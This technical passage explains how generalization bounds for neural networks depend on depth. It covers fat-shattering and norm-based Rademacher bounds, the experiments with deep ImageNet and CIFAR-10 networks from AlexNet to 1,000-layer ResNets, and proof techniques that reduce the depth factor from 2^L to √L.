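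Corollary 4 gives a sufficient condition, so it doesn't show that a network with fewer examples or larger weights will fail. It also covers only units whose output and slope are bounded. A ReLU's slope is bounded but its output isn't, so the corollary doesn't directly apply to ReLU networks. The technique extends to other functions built from a fixed number of weighted sums and smooth steps. Bartlett mentions radial basis function networks, whose units respond to the distance between the input and a stored point.

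### What the lower bound applies to

Bartlett also gave a lower bound showing that Theorem 1 can't be improved by more than logarithmic factors for the classes he considered. This doesn't prove that a deep network needs exponentially many examples.

Anthony and Bartlett prove a lower bound of this kind for any class of functions with outputs between 0 and 1, where an output above 1/2 means "yes". If the class contains a function, it must also contain that function shifted up or down by any constant. A function's margin error is the share of cases it fails to classify correctly with margin γ, and the learner has to come within ε of the smallest margin error in the class. For small ε, any method then needs on the order of d/ε² examples on some distribution, where d is the fat-shattering dimension of the class at margin 2γ, after clipping the outputs to within 4γ of 1/2.

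The proof starts with d points that the class shatters at margin 2γ. Each point has a reference level, and the functions in the class can pass above or below these levels in every combination. At least d/2 of the levels lie on the same side of 1/2. Shifting the functions by a constant brings these levels close enough to 1/2 that the functions can label the corresponding points in every way, with a margin of at least γ around 1/2. The learner therefore can't infer the label of one of these points from the labels of the others, so the VC lower bound applies.

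Without the condition on shifts, the result can fail. Anthony and Bartlett describe the class of all functions whose outputs stay above 1/2 by at least some fixed amount. These functions can vary wildly, so the class's fat-shattering dimension can be infinite, but there is nothing to learn because every function classifies every input as "yes".

This lower bound connects the number of examples to the fat-shattering dimension. Corollary 4 gives only an upper bound on that dimension in terms of depth, so the dimension of a deep network could be far smaller than (cA)^(L(L+1)). To show that the exponential growth in the number of examples is unavoidable, someone would have to find networks with small weights whose dimension is that large. The textbook doesn't do this. Its lower bounds on the fat-shattering dimension of networks depend on the size of the network or the input dimension, not on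 the norms of the weights, as *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) points out.

In some cases the bound in Corollary 4 is far too high. If the weight magnitudes at each unit add up to at most 1 and the sigmoid's slope is at most 1, no layer can enlarge the largest difference between two sets of inputs, so the slope of the whole network never exceeds 1, whatever its depth. For a single input between −1 and 1 and a margin of 0.1, the result of Ashlagi and colleagues then limits the fat-shattering dimension to 11, because only 11 points fit into that range at least 0.2 apart. At ten layers, Corollary 4 gives about 10⁵³. With many inputs, Corollary 4 can give the smaller limit, because the number of points that fit grows exponentially with the number of inputs, while the bound in Corollary 4 grows only logarithmically.

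Counting weights can also give a much lower figure. Anthony and Bartlett prove a second bound for networks with small weights, using a fine grid of possible weight settings. If s is the steepest slope of the sigmoid and sA is above 1 by a fixed amount, the fat-shattering dimension is at most of order

W·(L·log(sA) + log W + log(1/γ)).

This bound depends on the size of the weights and the margin only through logarithms. For a million weights, sA = 2, outputs between −1 and 1, and a margin of 1, the explicit version gives about 660 million at ten layers and 1.7 billion at a hundred. The last column of the table above, which uses the same weight limit and margin, gives 10⁶⁶ at ten layers.

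Both bounds hold, so the smaller one applies. If the number of weights is fixed, depth increases the bound by at most a factor of about L. Exponential growth with depth arises only in a guarantee that allows layers of any width, and part of that growth came from the method of proof. Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2002), in *Empirical margin distributions and bounding the generalization error of combined classifiers*, kept the error bound independent of width and reduced the factor in it from (sA)^(L(L+1)/2)/γ^L to (sA)^L/γ, which is still exponential in depth when sA is above 1.

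## What happened when image networks became very deep, 2012 to 2020

Between 2012 and 2015, the winning networks in the main image-recognition contest went from 8 layers to 152. The training set stayed the same, and the error fell by more than three quarters. With cA = 2 and a margin of 1, Bartlett's corollary limits the fat-shattering dimension to about 10²¹ for 8 layers and about 10⁷⁰⁰⁰ for 152. The corollary doesn't strictly cover these networks, because they use ReLUs, and whether their success contradicts the bounds is a separate question. But the results made it hard to believe that the need for data grows with depth as fast as the bounds do.

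### From 8 layers to 152 on ImageNet

The contest used ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the contest supplied the same 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 categories from 2012 to 2014. The 2015 winners, He, Zhang and colleagues, also trained on the 2012 set (*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, 2015). The contest measured top-5 error, the share of 100,000 test images whose correct category is not among the model's five best guesses. The layer counts below are from the slides of a 2016 talk that He, Zhang and colleagues gave on their paper.

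| Year | Entry | Layers (L) | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet (winner) | 8 | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai (winner) | 8 | 11.7% |
| 2014 | VGG (second place) | 19 | 7.3% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (winner) | 22 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet (winner) | 152 | 3.57% |

A trained human misclassifies about 5% of ImageNet images, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The 2017 winner of the ImageNet challenge had an error rate of 2.25%, and the organizers then retired the classification task.

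All five entries are convolutional networks. In a convolutional layer, each unit takes input from only a small patch of the image, and the layer applies the same few weights, called a filter, at every position, so a layer can have many units but few weights.

The networks changed in other ways besides depth. The error fell by almost 5 points between 2012 and 2013 with no extra layers. AlexNet's first filters covered 11 by 11 pixels, while VGG's covered 3 by 3. ResNet added batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network to a standard average and spread, and trained on randomly resized copies of the images. ResNet's 3.57% error came from averaging the outputs of six networks, only two of which had 152 layers. A single 152-layer network had a top-5 error of 4.49% on the validation set, a separate group of 50,000 images.

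The number of weights followed no trend. AlexNet had 60 million (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*), and VGG had 144 million. GoogLeNet (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014, *Going Deeper with Convolutions*) had a twelfth as many as AlexNet, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). The 152-layer ResNet had about 60 million, calculated from its layer sizes, which is about the same number as AlexNet in 19 times as many layers.

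### Changing only the depth

Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) ran a more controlled comparison in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, the paper that introduced the VGG networks. They kept the rest of the design fixed and increased the depth L from 11 to 19 layers. The error fell as they added layers and leveled off at 19. The number of weights rose only from 133 million to 144 million, because about 124 million of them are in the last three layers, which were the same in every version.

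"Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition" compares a 13-layer network with a shallower one, made by replacing each pair of layers with 3-by-3 filters with a single layer of 5-by-5 filters. The single layer covers the same patch of the image as the pair but has 25 weights for every 18 in the pair. The shallower network's top-1 error, the share of images for which its best guess is wrong, was 7% higher.

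Simonyan and Zisserman suggested that still deeper models might help on larger datasets. A year later, much deeper models helped on the same dataset, so a shortage of data had not caused the leveling off at 19 layers. The cause may have been the difficulty of training deep networks. Simonyan and Zisserman couldn't at first train their deeper versions from random weights, so they started them with layers from the trained 11-layer network. They later found that a better way of choosing the random weights made this unnecessary.

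### Plain networks that fit their own training data worse

Kaiming He and colleagues found that adding layers eventually made networks worse. On ImageNet, a plain network, which simply stacks layers, had a top-1 validation error of 27.94% with 18 layers and 28.54% with 34. They saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories. A plain network with 56 layers had a higher test error there than one with 20, and with 110 layers the error was above 60%.

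The deeper networks also had higher error on the training images. A network trained on too little data would normally fit its training images well and fail on new ones.

The extra layers did not have to raise the training error. If 36 layers that pass their input on unchanged were added to the trained 20-layer network, the result would have 56 layers and exactly the same training error. The best 56-layer network must therefore fit the training data at least as well as the 20-layer one, but training did not find a network that good. In the terms used earlier, optimization error had increased, while approximation error could only have stayed the same or fallen.

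On ImageNet, training for three times as long didn't solve the problem. The usual explanation was vanishing gradients, where the signal used to adjust the early layers shrinks to almost nothing as it passes back through the network. But Kaiming He and colleagues found that the gradients were a healthy size. They conjectured that deep plain networks might converge exponentially slowly, but didn't establish the cause.

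Their solution was the residual network, or ResNet, in which each layer or small group of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. A block of two layers computes

y = F(x) + x,

where F is what the two layers would compute on their own. To pass its input on unchanged, the block only needs F to be zero, which training can reach by shrinking the weights. The connection that carries x around the layers, called a shortcut, has no weights of its own.

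With 18 layers, the residual network's error on ImageNet was 27.88%, about the same as the plain network's. With 34 layers, its error was 25.03%, 3.5 points lower than that of the plain 34-layer network, which had the same number of weights. Deeper versions used blocks of three layers, and the error fell to 22.85% at 50 layers, 21.75% at 101 and 21.43% at 152. Going from 101 to 152 layers lowered the error by only about a third of a point.

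In a second paper, *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) proposed an explanation for why the shortcuts help. If we ignore the nonlinearities, a plain network multiplies its input by one matrix after another, while a residual network adds a sum of corrections to its input. Part of the gradient therefore travels back along the shortcuts without any multiplication, so the gradient can't easily vanish.

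In one test, researchers multiplied both the shortcut and the correction by one half in each of the 54 blocks of a 110-layer residual network. A signal that follows only the shortcuts then shrinks by a factor of 2⁵⁴, or about 10¹⁶. The test error on CIFAR-10 rose from 6.61% to 12.35%, and the training error rose too. Putting adjustable weights on the shortcuts similarly raised the test error to 12.22%, even though such a network can represent everything the original can.

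### What happened at 1,202 layers

On CIFAR-10, the first paper by He and colleagues reports these results for residual networks whose layers all had the same widths:

| Layers (L) | Weights | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.27 million | 8.75% |
| 32 | 0.46 million | 7.51% |
| 44 | 0.66 million | 7.17% |
| 56 | 0.85 million | 6.97% |
| 110 | 1.7 million | 6.43% |
| 1,202 | 19.4 million | 7.93% |

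The 110-layer figure is the best of five runs, which averaged 6.61% with a standard deviation of 0.16.

The 1,202-layer network trained successfully, with an error below 0.1% on the training images. The 110-layer network had a similar training error but did better on the test images, so the generalization gap was larger for the deeper network. He and colleagues attributed this to overfitting. They thought that a network with 19.4 million weights might be unnecessarily large for 50,000 images, and noted that they had not used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, or other strong methods against overfitting.

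Within a few months, two groups showed that a network with more than 1,000 layers could do better than a shallower one on the same dataset. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, randomly skipped some blocks for each small batch of training images and let the shortcuts carry the signal past them. A block's chance of staying in fell steadily from almost 100% for the first block to 50% for the last. A 1,202-layer network has 600 blocks, of which about 450 are active in an average training step. At test time all the blocks are active, and the network multiplies each block's correction by the chance that the block stayed in during training.

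In their second paper, He and colleagues changed the order of operations inside each block without changing the number of layers. The original block applies a ReLU after adding the correction, so every block sets negative values on the main path to zero. The new block applies batch normalization and the ReLU before the weights, so the only operation left on the main path is addition.

| Method | Shallower network | Deeper network |
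|---|---|---|
| Original, He and colleagues (2015) | 6.43% (110 layers) | 7.93% (1,202 layers) |
| Original, rerun by Huang and colleagues | 6.41% (110 layers) | 6.67% (1,202 layers) |
| Stochastic depth, Huang and colleagues | 5.25% (110 layers) | 4.91% (1,202 layers) |
| Original block, He and colleagues (2016) | 5.93% (164 layers) | 7.61% (1,001 layers) |
| Reordered block, He and colleagues (2016) | 5.46% (164 layers) | 4.92% (1,001 layers) |

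The rerun weakens the original finding even without any change to the method. Huang and colleagues trained the ordinary 1,202-layer network for 300 passes through the data, compared with about 160 in the first experiment, and kept the version with the lowest error on 5,000 held-out images. The 1,202-layer network still had a higher error than the 110-layer one, but only by about a quarter of a percentage point, not much more than the variation between runs of the 110-layer network.

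At 1,001 layers, the reordered block made training much easier, and the network reached the lowest training loss of any that He and colleagues examined. At 110 and 164 layers, the block led to slightly higher training loss but lower test error, so it also reduced the generalization gap. They thought batch normalization probably caused this reduction.

ImageNet has about 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, but the original design seemed to reach a limit there too. A 200-layer network had a lower training error than a 152-layer one but a higher top-1 error (21.8% against 21.3%), which suggested that it needed more data. With the reordered block, the 200-layer network had the lower top-1 error (20.7% against 21.1%) on the same data. Stochastic depth didn't help a 152-layer network on ImageNet, where the error was 21.98% with it and 21.78% without it.

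More training data affected error much more than any change of depth in either table. The CIFAR-10 figures above come from training on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the images as well as the originals. Without these copies, Huang and colleagues' 110-layer network had an error of 13.63% instead of 6.41%.

### Test error that falls and then rises

These experiments compared a few depths and often changed the training method too. Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2021) studied depth more systematically in *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, first posted in 2020. Earlier work had found that adding width reduces test error in networks that fit the training data exactly, and they asked whether adding depth does the same.

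They trained residual networks with 18 different depths, from 10 to 100 layers, on 25,000 randomly chosen images from CIFAR-10. The width, measured by the number of filters in the first of four stages, was 16, 32 or 64, and the number of filters doubled at each later stage. They trained every network for 500 passes through the data, randomly cropping and mirroring the images, and averaged the results over three runs.

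At all three widths, the test loss (here the average squared error) first fell with depth and then rose. The training loss was close to zero, so the optimization trouble that affected plain networks can't explain the rise. Increasing the width at a fixed depth kept reducing the test error. Both changes add weights (at width 64, going from 34 layers to 100 adds about 39 million), so the number of weights alone can't explain why extra depth eventually hurt performance while extra width improved it.

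At width 8, the test loss leveled off but didn't clearly rise. These narrow networks hadn't fully fitted the training data even at large depths, which is consistent with the idea that the loss starts to rise only once a network can fit all the data. To check that the effect didn't depend on one sample size, the experiment was repeated with 5,000 training images instead of 25,000, and the loss again increased with depth. Finding out how much more data a deeper network needs would require measuring how the best depth changes as the sample grows.

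Two further results suggest that the effect doesn't depend only on the number of layers. To go beyond 30 layers, Nichani and colleagues added blocks only to the third stage, where the network has already shrunk the image. In a separate comparison, adding blocks there gave worse results than adding them to the first stage. Larger filters also increased the test loss when the depth was held at 10 or 18 layers.

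They repeated the experiment with simpler convolutional networks that had no shortcuts, on small versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. Past a certain depth, test accuracy fell sharply, approaching that of a wide network without convolutions and sometimes falling below it. Very deep convolutional networks seemed to lose the advantage of processing nearby pixels together.

The 2016 experiments limit how far this finding extends. Networks with more than 1,000 layers did better than networks with 110 or 164 when they used stochastic depth or the reordered block. The largest depth in the U-shaped curves for residual networks is only a tenth of 1,000 layers. Nichani and colleagues cite the original 1,202-layer result as an earlier sign of the same effect, but changes in training and block design reversed that result. The depth at which test error starts to rise, if it rises at all, therefore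 depends heavily on the architecture and the training method.

### A linear model of the best depth

Nichani and colleagues also studied networks of infinite width. Training such a network is equivalent to kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new image from its similarity to each training image. The network's design determines the similarity score, or kernel, for any two images. Kernel regression fits the training data exactly at every depth and involves no random starting weights. With 250 planes and 250 trucks from CIFAR-10 as training data, the test error again fell and then rose as depth increased.

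To find out why, they removed the nonlinear functions from the network. The similarity of two images x and x′ is then xᵀΘx′, where entry (i, j) of the matrix Θ gives the importance of pixel i in one image together with pixel j in the other. For a network that averages over all positions before its last layer, every entry of Θ starts at 1, so only the average brightness of each image matters. Each convolutional layer with filters three pixels wide then replaces every entry with the sum of itself and its two neighbors along the diagonal:

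new Θ(i, j) = Θ(i − 1, j − 1) + Θ(i, j) + Θ(i + 1, j + 1),

where entries beyond the edge of the image count as zero. The matrix is also rescaled, which doesn't affect the predictions.

For an image that is a single row of four pixels, five layers give these values:

| Pair of pixels | Entries of Θ after five layers |
|---|---|
| A pixel with itself | 89, 144, 144, 89 |
| Neighbors | 70, 99, 70 |
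| Two apart | 32, 32 |
| The two ends | 1 |

As layers are added, the links between distant pixels weaken first. With many more layers, even the links between neighbors become negligible, and the kernel treats every pixel separately. A shallow network of this kind instead averages over the whole image. Recognizing objects usually requires something between these extremes, which suggests that an intermediate depth works best.

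This explanation requires the zeros at the edge. If the image instead wraps around, so that the last pixel is next to the first, only the scale of Θ changes with depth.

Nichani and colleagues then split the test error into two parts. Variance comes from noise in the training labels, and bias is the error that would remain without noise. If there are more pixels p than training examples m, and the noise has variance σ², the variance part is at least

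σ²·m/(p − m − 1),

and it reaches this minimum only when Θ is proportional to the inverse of the pixels' covariance matrix. The bias falls as Θ moves closer to ββᵀ, where β is the list of true pixel weights. Neither condition favors shallow or deep networks in general. In one demonstration, they chose the covariance so that the variance was lowest at 50 convolutional layers.

For a test on real images, they took 50 handwritten zeros and 50 ones, calculated a β that separates the two digits perfectly, and repeatedly trained on 10 of the 100 images. The average loss on all 100 first fell and then rose as depth increased. It was lowest at about the depth where Θ was best aligned with β.

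As with the linear units that Bartlett considered, extra layers can't raise the VC dimension of this model above the number of inputs. Its test error still depends on depth, because many weighted sums of the pixels fit the training data, and depth affects which of them the network learns.

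## Removing the exponential cost of depth, 2015 to 2018

When 152-layer networks appeared, the bounds that held for any width still generally grew exponentially with depth L. Bartlett's 1996 recursion had an exponent quadratic in L, and Koltchinskii and Panchenko had made it linear. From 2015 on, theorists reduced the explicit depth factor from 2^L to L^(3/2) and then to √L, and removed it under strong assumptions. All of these bounds also contain a product of the norms of the weight matrices, one per layer, which can grow exponentially with depth.

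In what follows, inputs have length at most B, the margin is γ, and h is the width. Fⱼ and Sⱼ are the Frobenius and spectral norms of layer j's matrix, and ΠF and ΠS are the products of these norms over all L layers. The networks use ReLUs and leave out the added constants. Apart from constants and logarithms, the main bounds all have the form

gap ≤ (depth factor) × B × (product of norms) / (γ√m),

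so the number of examples they require grows as the square of the depth factor and of the product.

### A factor of 2 for every layer

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, asked whether limits on the size of the weights could be enough to guarantee generalization in networks of unlimited width. For the Frobenius norm the answer was yes, with a gap of order

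2^(L−1) · B · ΠF / (γ√m).

Later papers usually round the first factor to 2^L. Each layer multiplies the number of training examples the bound requires by 4 times the layer's squared Frobenius norm. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) states the bound in this form.

The factor of 2 comes from a technique called peeling, which removes one layer at a time. The starting point is the Rademacher complexity, which depends on the largest signed sum (the sum of the outputs, each multiplied by its random sign) that any network in the class can reach. One round of peeling goes as follows:

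1. The last layer takes a weighted sum of the hidden units below it. The signed sum of the network's outputs therefore can't exceed F_L times the length of the signed sum of the hidden layer's output vectors.
2. That length is greatest when a single hidden unit has all the weight that the Frobenius norm allows. Doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output, so spreading the weight over several units only averages their squared signed sums, and an average can't beat the best unit. This is why the width drops out.
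3. The signed sum for the one remaining unit can be far from zero in either direction. The proof bounds the positive and the negative case separately and adds the two. Because the signs are random, both cases have the same average, so the bound doubles.
4. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so taking it away can only make the random signs easier to match. What remains is the norm of the hidden layer's matrix times a signed sum for a network with one layer fewer.

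After L − 1 rounds, only the inputs are left. The signed sum of m vectors of length at most B has average length at most B√m, because the products between different vectors cancel on average. Dividing by m gives the bound.

The doubling in step 3 happens even if every norm is 1. Neyshabur and his co-authors could avoid it for antisymmetric nonlinearities, where negating the input negates the output, but the ReLU isn't antisymmetric.

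Limiting the length of each unit's incoming weights separately, instead of limiting the whole matrix, doesn't work for unlimited width. A unit can be replaced with h identical copies and a new unit on top that averages them, with a weight of 1/h on each. The network computes the same function, but the averaging unit's weights have length 1/√h. Repeating this makes the product of the limits as small as desired, so with three or more layers that product guarantees nothing.

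The 2015 paper also states that an exponential dependence on depth is unavoidable when the limit is on the overall size of the weights. The argument uses a network that can label 2^D points in every possible way with margin 1, although ΠF is only about √D·2^D. The number of examples that any method needs on the worst distribution therefore grows almost in proportion to ΠF. If every layer can have a norm of 2, ΠF can reach 2^L, and the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with depth. This growth comes from the product of the norms, so the argument doesn't show that the extra factor of 2 per layer is necessary.

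### Adding up the layers' errors

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, replaced the product of Frobenius norms with the product of spectral norms, which is never larger and often much smaller. Their bound also uses a third norm, Gⱼ, which adds up the lengths of the incoming weight vectors of all the units in layer j. For the 100-by-100 identity matrix, this third norm is 100, compared with a spectral norm of 1. The gap is of order

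B · ΠS · (Σⱼ (Gⱼ/Sⱼ)^(2/3))^(3/2) / (γ√m).

Gⱼ is never smaller than Sⱼ, so each of the L terms in the sum is at least 1, and the depth factor is at least L^(3/2). If every layer is the identity matrix above, the factor is 100·L^(3/2).

The exponent 3/2 comes from dividing an error among the layers. Like Bartlett's 1996 proof, this proof replaces all possible networks with a finite list that approximates them. An error made in one layer is multiplied by at most the spectral norm of each layer above it. If these norms are all 1 and the output may be off by ε, each of the L layers can contribute an error of ε/L. The logarithm of the number of matrices needed to approximate one layer grows as the inverse square of its allowed error, or L²/ε². The list for the whole network contains every combination of these matrices, so the logarithms add up to L·L²/ε² = L³/ε². The gap depends on the square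 root of this sum, which is proportional to L^(3/2). When the layers differ in size, the best division gives them unequal shares of the error, which produces the exponents 2/3 and 3/2 in the formula.

Gⱼ can also measure the distance from a reference matrix chosen before seeing the data. Bartlett and colleagues suggest the identity for residual networks, so that Gⱼ measures only how far a layer is from passing its input on unchanged. The ratio Gⱼ/Sⱼ can then be below 1, so L^(3/2) is no longer the minimum depth factor. With a reference of zero, even a network with B·ΠS/γ = 1 gets a vacuous bound once L reaches about the cube root of m, which is 37 layers for 50,000 examples.

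A month later, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017) derived a similar bound by a different method in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*. PAC-Bayes theory gives guarantees for a network with random noise in its weights. These guarantees include a penalty equal to the sum of the squared weights divided by twice the variance of the noise, so a network that tolerates more noise gets a better guarantee.

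How much noise a network tolerates depends on its depth. If the noise in each layer has a spectral norm Uⱼ of at most Sⱼ/L, the output changes by at most

e · B · ΠS · Σⱼ (Uⱼ/Sⱼ),

where e is about 2.72. Each layer magnifies the disturbances from below by a factor of at most 1 + 1/L beyond its own norm, and L such factors multiply to less than e. The disturbances therefore add up from layer to layer instead of compounding. Width enters because the noise affects every weight, and a random h-by-h matrix has a spectral norm that grows as √h. Keeping the change in output below a quarter of the margin means reducing the noise in proportion to L√h. The resulting gap is of order

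B · ΠS · L · √(h · Σⱼ (Fⱼ/Sⱼ)²) / (γ√m),

with a depth factor of at least L^(3/2)·√h.

Logarithms aside, this bound is never better than the final version of Bartlett and colleagues' bound, because Gⱼ is at most √h·Fⱼ. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge this and also compare their bound with the VC bound, which is of order Lh/√m for L layers of width h. Even if B·ΠS/γ is 1, theirs is smaller only when Fⱼ/Sⱼ is well below √(h/L). For 100 layers of 1,000 units, that means a ratio below about 3, although the ratio for a matrix of that size can be as high as 32. Because the ratio is never below 1, a network with more layers than units per layer can't meet the condition.

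### From 2^L to the square root of L

In *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (2017, published in 2018), Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir returned to peeling and the Frobenius norm. The factor of 2 from a single peeling step is generally unavoidable, so they made these factors multiply inside a logarithm.

Let Q be the largest signed sum that any network in the class can reach for a given set of signs. The goal is to bound the average of Q over all the signs. For any positive number λ, the proof runs as follows:

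1. The average of Q is at most (1/λ)·ln(average of e^(λQ)). This is Jensen's inequality, and it holds because the exponential function curves upward.
2. Peel the layers inside the exponential. Each norm Fⱼ moves into the exponent, where it multiplies λ. The factor of 2 stays in front of the average, because the proof adds a positive case and a negative case as before.
3. After all the layers, the average of e^(λQ) is at most 2^L times the average of e^(λZ), where Z is ΠF times the length of the signed sum of the inputs.
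4. Take the logarithm and divide by λ. The factor 2^L becomes L·ln 2/λ, so each layer now adds a fixed amount instead of doubling the bound.
5. The average of Z is at most ΠF·B√m. Flipping one sign changes Z by at most 2·ΠF·B, so Z rarely strays far from its average, and its fluctuations add at most λ·(ΠF)²·B²·m/2.

A small λ makes the depth term large, and a large λ makes the fluctuation term large. The best choice is λ = √(2L·ln 2)/(ΠF·B√m), which makes the two equal. After division by m, the Rademacher complexity is at most

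B · ΠF · (√(2·ln 2·L) + 1) / √m.

For ten layers, the factor in parentheses is 4.7, compared with 512 under ordinary peeling. For 152 layers, it is 15.5, compared with about 3 × 10⁴⁵. Both proofs cover the same networks with the same limits on their weights, so the factor 2^L came entirely from the earlier proof.

Replacing the exponential with a faster-growing function might reduce the factor further, because the inverse of such a function grows more slowly than the logarithm. Golowich and colleagues considered this, but the average over the inputs at the end of the peeling then becomes difficult to control.

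The same method works for Bartlett's 1996 limit, where the weight magnitudes at each unit add up to at most A. If each of the n inputs lies between −B and B, and the nonlinearity has a slope of at most 1 and is zero at zero, the Rademacher complexity is at most 2B·A^L·√(L + 1 + ln n)/√m. For A = 1, ten layers and 100 inputs, the square of 2√(L + 1 + ln n) is about 62, compared with 10³³ for the corresponding factor in Bartlett's corollary.

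### A bound that doesn't depend on depth

For at least one class of deep networks, even √L is too much. Consider a network whose first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs and whose other layers each have one unit with one weight. Since a ReLU passes positive factors through unchanged, the whole chain computes

(w₂·w₃·…·w_L) · max(0, w₁·x)

when the later weights are positive, and zero if a later weight before the last ReLU is negative. With a ReLU after every layer, as in the paper's example, a thousand such layers can compute exactly the same functions as one, as long as the product of the norms has the same limit. The number of examples required therefore can't depend on L, but the √L bound still grows.

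Golowich and colleagues extended this idea to networks with ordinary matrices. A matrix stretches vectors by different factors in different perpendicular directions. The spectral norm is the largest of these factors, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. The two norms are equal only if all but one of the factors are zero. Such a matrix has rank one, so it reduces each input to a single number and outputs a fixed vector multiplied by that number.

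The argument then has four steps:

1. Suppose ΠF is at most M and ΠS is at least Γ. The ratios Fⱼ/Sⱼ are all at least 1, and their product is at most M/Γ. Among the first r layers, at least one must therefore have a ratio of at most (M/Γ)^(1/r), which is close to 1 when r is large. With M/Γ = 10 and r = 100, some layer has a ratio of at most 1.023.
2. Replace that layer's matrix with its closest rank-one matrix. In the example, this changes the output by at most 22% of B·ΠS, the largest output the network could have.
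3. Everything above the replaced layer now depends on one number. The deep network has become a network of at most r layers followed by a function of a single variable.
4. The spectral norms limit the slope of that function. On a fine grid, a function with limited slope can be approximated by one that goes up a step, goes down a step or stays level at each point. The number of these functions doesn't depend on how many layers compute the original one.

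The only depth that still matters is r, which the proof is free to choose. The shallow network costs about √(r/m), and the approximation costs about √(log(M/Γ)/r). Increasing r raises the first and lowers the second. Apart from logarithms, they are equal when r is about √m, and both are then about m^(−1/4). Combined with the earlier result, the gap is of order

(B · M / γ) · min{m^(−1/4), √(L/m)},

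again without logarithms. Requiring ΠS to be at least Γ is less restrictive than it looks, since a network can't reach margin γ anywhere unless B·ΠS is at least γ.

Removing the depth factor makes the bound shrink more slowly as the number of training examples, m, grows. If the gap shrinks as m^(−1/4) instead of m^(−1/2), halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of 4 times. Golowich and colleagues also removed the depth factor from the bound by Bartlett and colleagues. With limits on the Frobenius norms, that bound then shrinks as m^(−1/8), so halving the gap takes 256 times as much data.

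Ignoring logarithmic factors, the depth-independent part of the minimum is smaller only if m^(−1/4) < √(L/m), which means L > √m. That is about 224 layers for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and about 1,130 for ImageNet's 1.28 million. The proof needs roughly √m layers to guarantee that one of them is close enough to rank one. The full bound also multiplies m^(−1/4) by (log m)^(3/4) and by a factor of at least 1 that depends on M/Γ. These factors raise the threshold for 50,000 examples to at least about 8,000 layers, so for most real networks the √(L/m) term gives the better guarantee.

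The bound also limits ΠF, which severely restricts a deep network. If each of 152 layers passes on just two perpendicular directions at full strength, each Frobenius norm is √2 and ΠF is 2⁷⁶, or about 8 × 10²². Scaling every layer down to a Frobenius norm of 1 would shrink the signal by the same factor. A very deep network with a small ΠF and a useful output can therefore carry little more than a single number through most of its layers.

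### Norms of 1 and norms of 2

The table below gives the factor multiplying 1/√m in each bound when B, γ and all the norms are 1, with constants and logarithms left out. The width is 100 in the PAC-Bayes row, and there are 50,000 examples in the last row.

| Bound | Depth factor | L = 10 | L = 50 | L = 152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur and colleagues, 2015 | 2^L | 1,024 | 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10⁴⁵ |
| Bartlett and colleagues, 2017 | L^(3/2) | 32 | 354 | 1,874 |
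| Neyshabur and colleagues, 2017 (PAC-Bayes) | L^(3/2)·√h | 316 | 3,536 | 18,740 |
| Golowich and colleagues, with depth | √L | 3.2 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Golowich and colleagues, without depth | m^(1/4) | 15 | 15 | 15 |

With 50,000 examples, √m is about 224, so any entry above 224 allows a gap of more than 1, which guarantees nothing. The 2015 bound and the PAC-Bayes bound are useless at ten layers, and the L^(3/2) bound is useless at 50 layers. The √L bound still limits the gap to about 6 percentage points at 152 layers, and it is smaller than the depth-independent bound at all three depths.

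If all the norms are 2 and the margin is still 1, every entry is multiplied by 2^L:

| Bound | L = 10 | L = 50 | L = 152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur and colleagues, 2015 | 1 million | 10³⁰ | 3 × 10⁹¹ |
| Bartlett and colleagues, 2017 | 32,000 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 10⁴⁹ |
| Neyshabur and colleagues, 2017 (PAC-Bayes) | 320,000 | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 10⁵⁰ |
| Golowich and colleagues, with depth | 3,200 | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 7 × 10⁴⁶ |
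| Golowich and colleagues, without depth | 15,000 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 × 10⁴⁶ |

Even the smallest entry, for ten layers, is about a billion examples for a gap of 10 percentage points. Golowich and colleagues point out that Frobenius norms of 2 are enough to bring back the factor 2^L, and they call the assumption of a constant product of norms quite restrictive in practice.

A larger margin can offset this growth. Doubling all the weights of a ReLU network multiplies its outputs, and so its margins, by 2^L, and the bound stays the same. The second table therefore describes networks whose larger weights don't give them larger margins. For a trained network, the important quantity is the ratio of the norm product to the margin.

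### Why the product of norms remains

A simple example shows that a bound of this kind can't drop the product in general. A chain of L one-unit linear layers multiplies its input by a single number of size up to ΠF. Suppose the sample is m copies of the input B. The sum of m random signs is typically about √m in size, and the chain's multiplier can take the same sign as the sum, so the chain's Rademacher complexity is of order B·ΠF/√m.

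This lower bound by Golowich and colleagues differs from their upper bound by a factor of √L. Proofs based on the Rademacher complexity of this class could therefore remove at most a factor of √L from the bound on the generalization gap, or L from the number of examples, and the product of norms would remain. Bartlett and colleagues have a similar lower bound for ReLU networks, which grows with the product of spectral norms but lacks the factor of L^(3/2) in their upper bound. These results limit what such proofs can guarantee, but a particular training method may still do better on a particular task.

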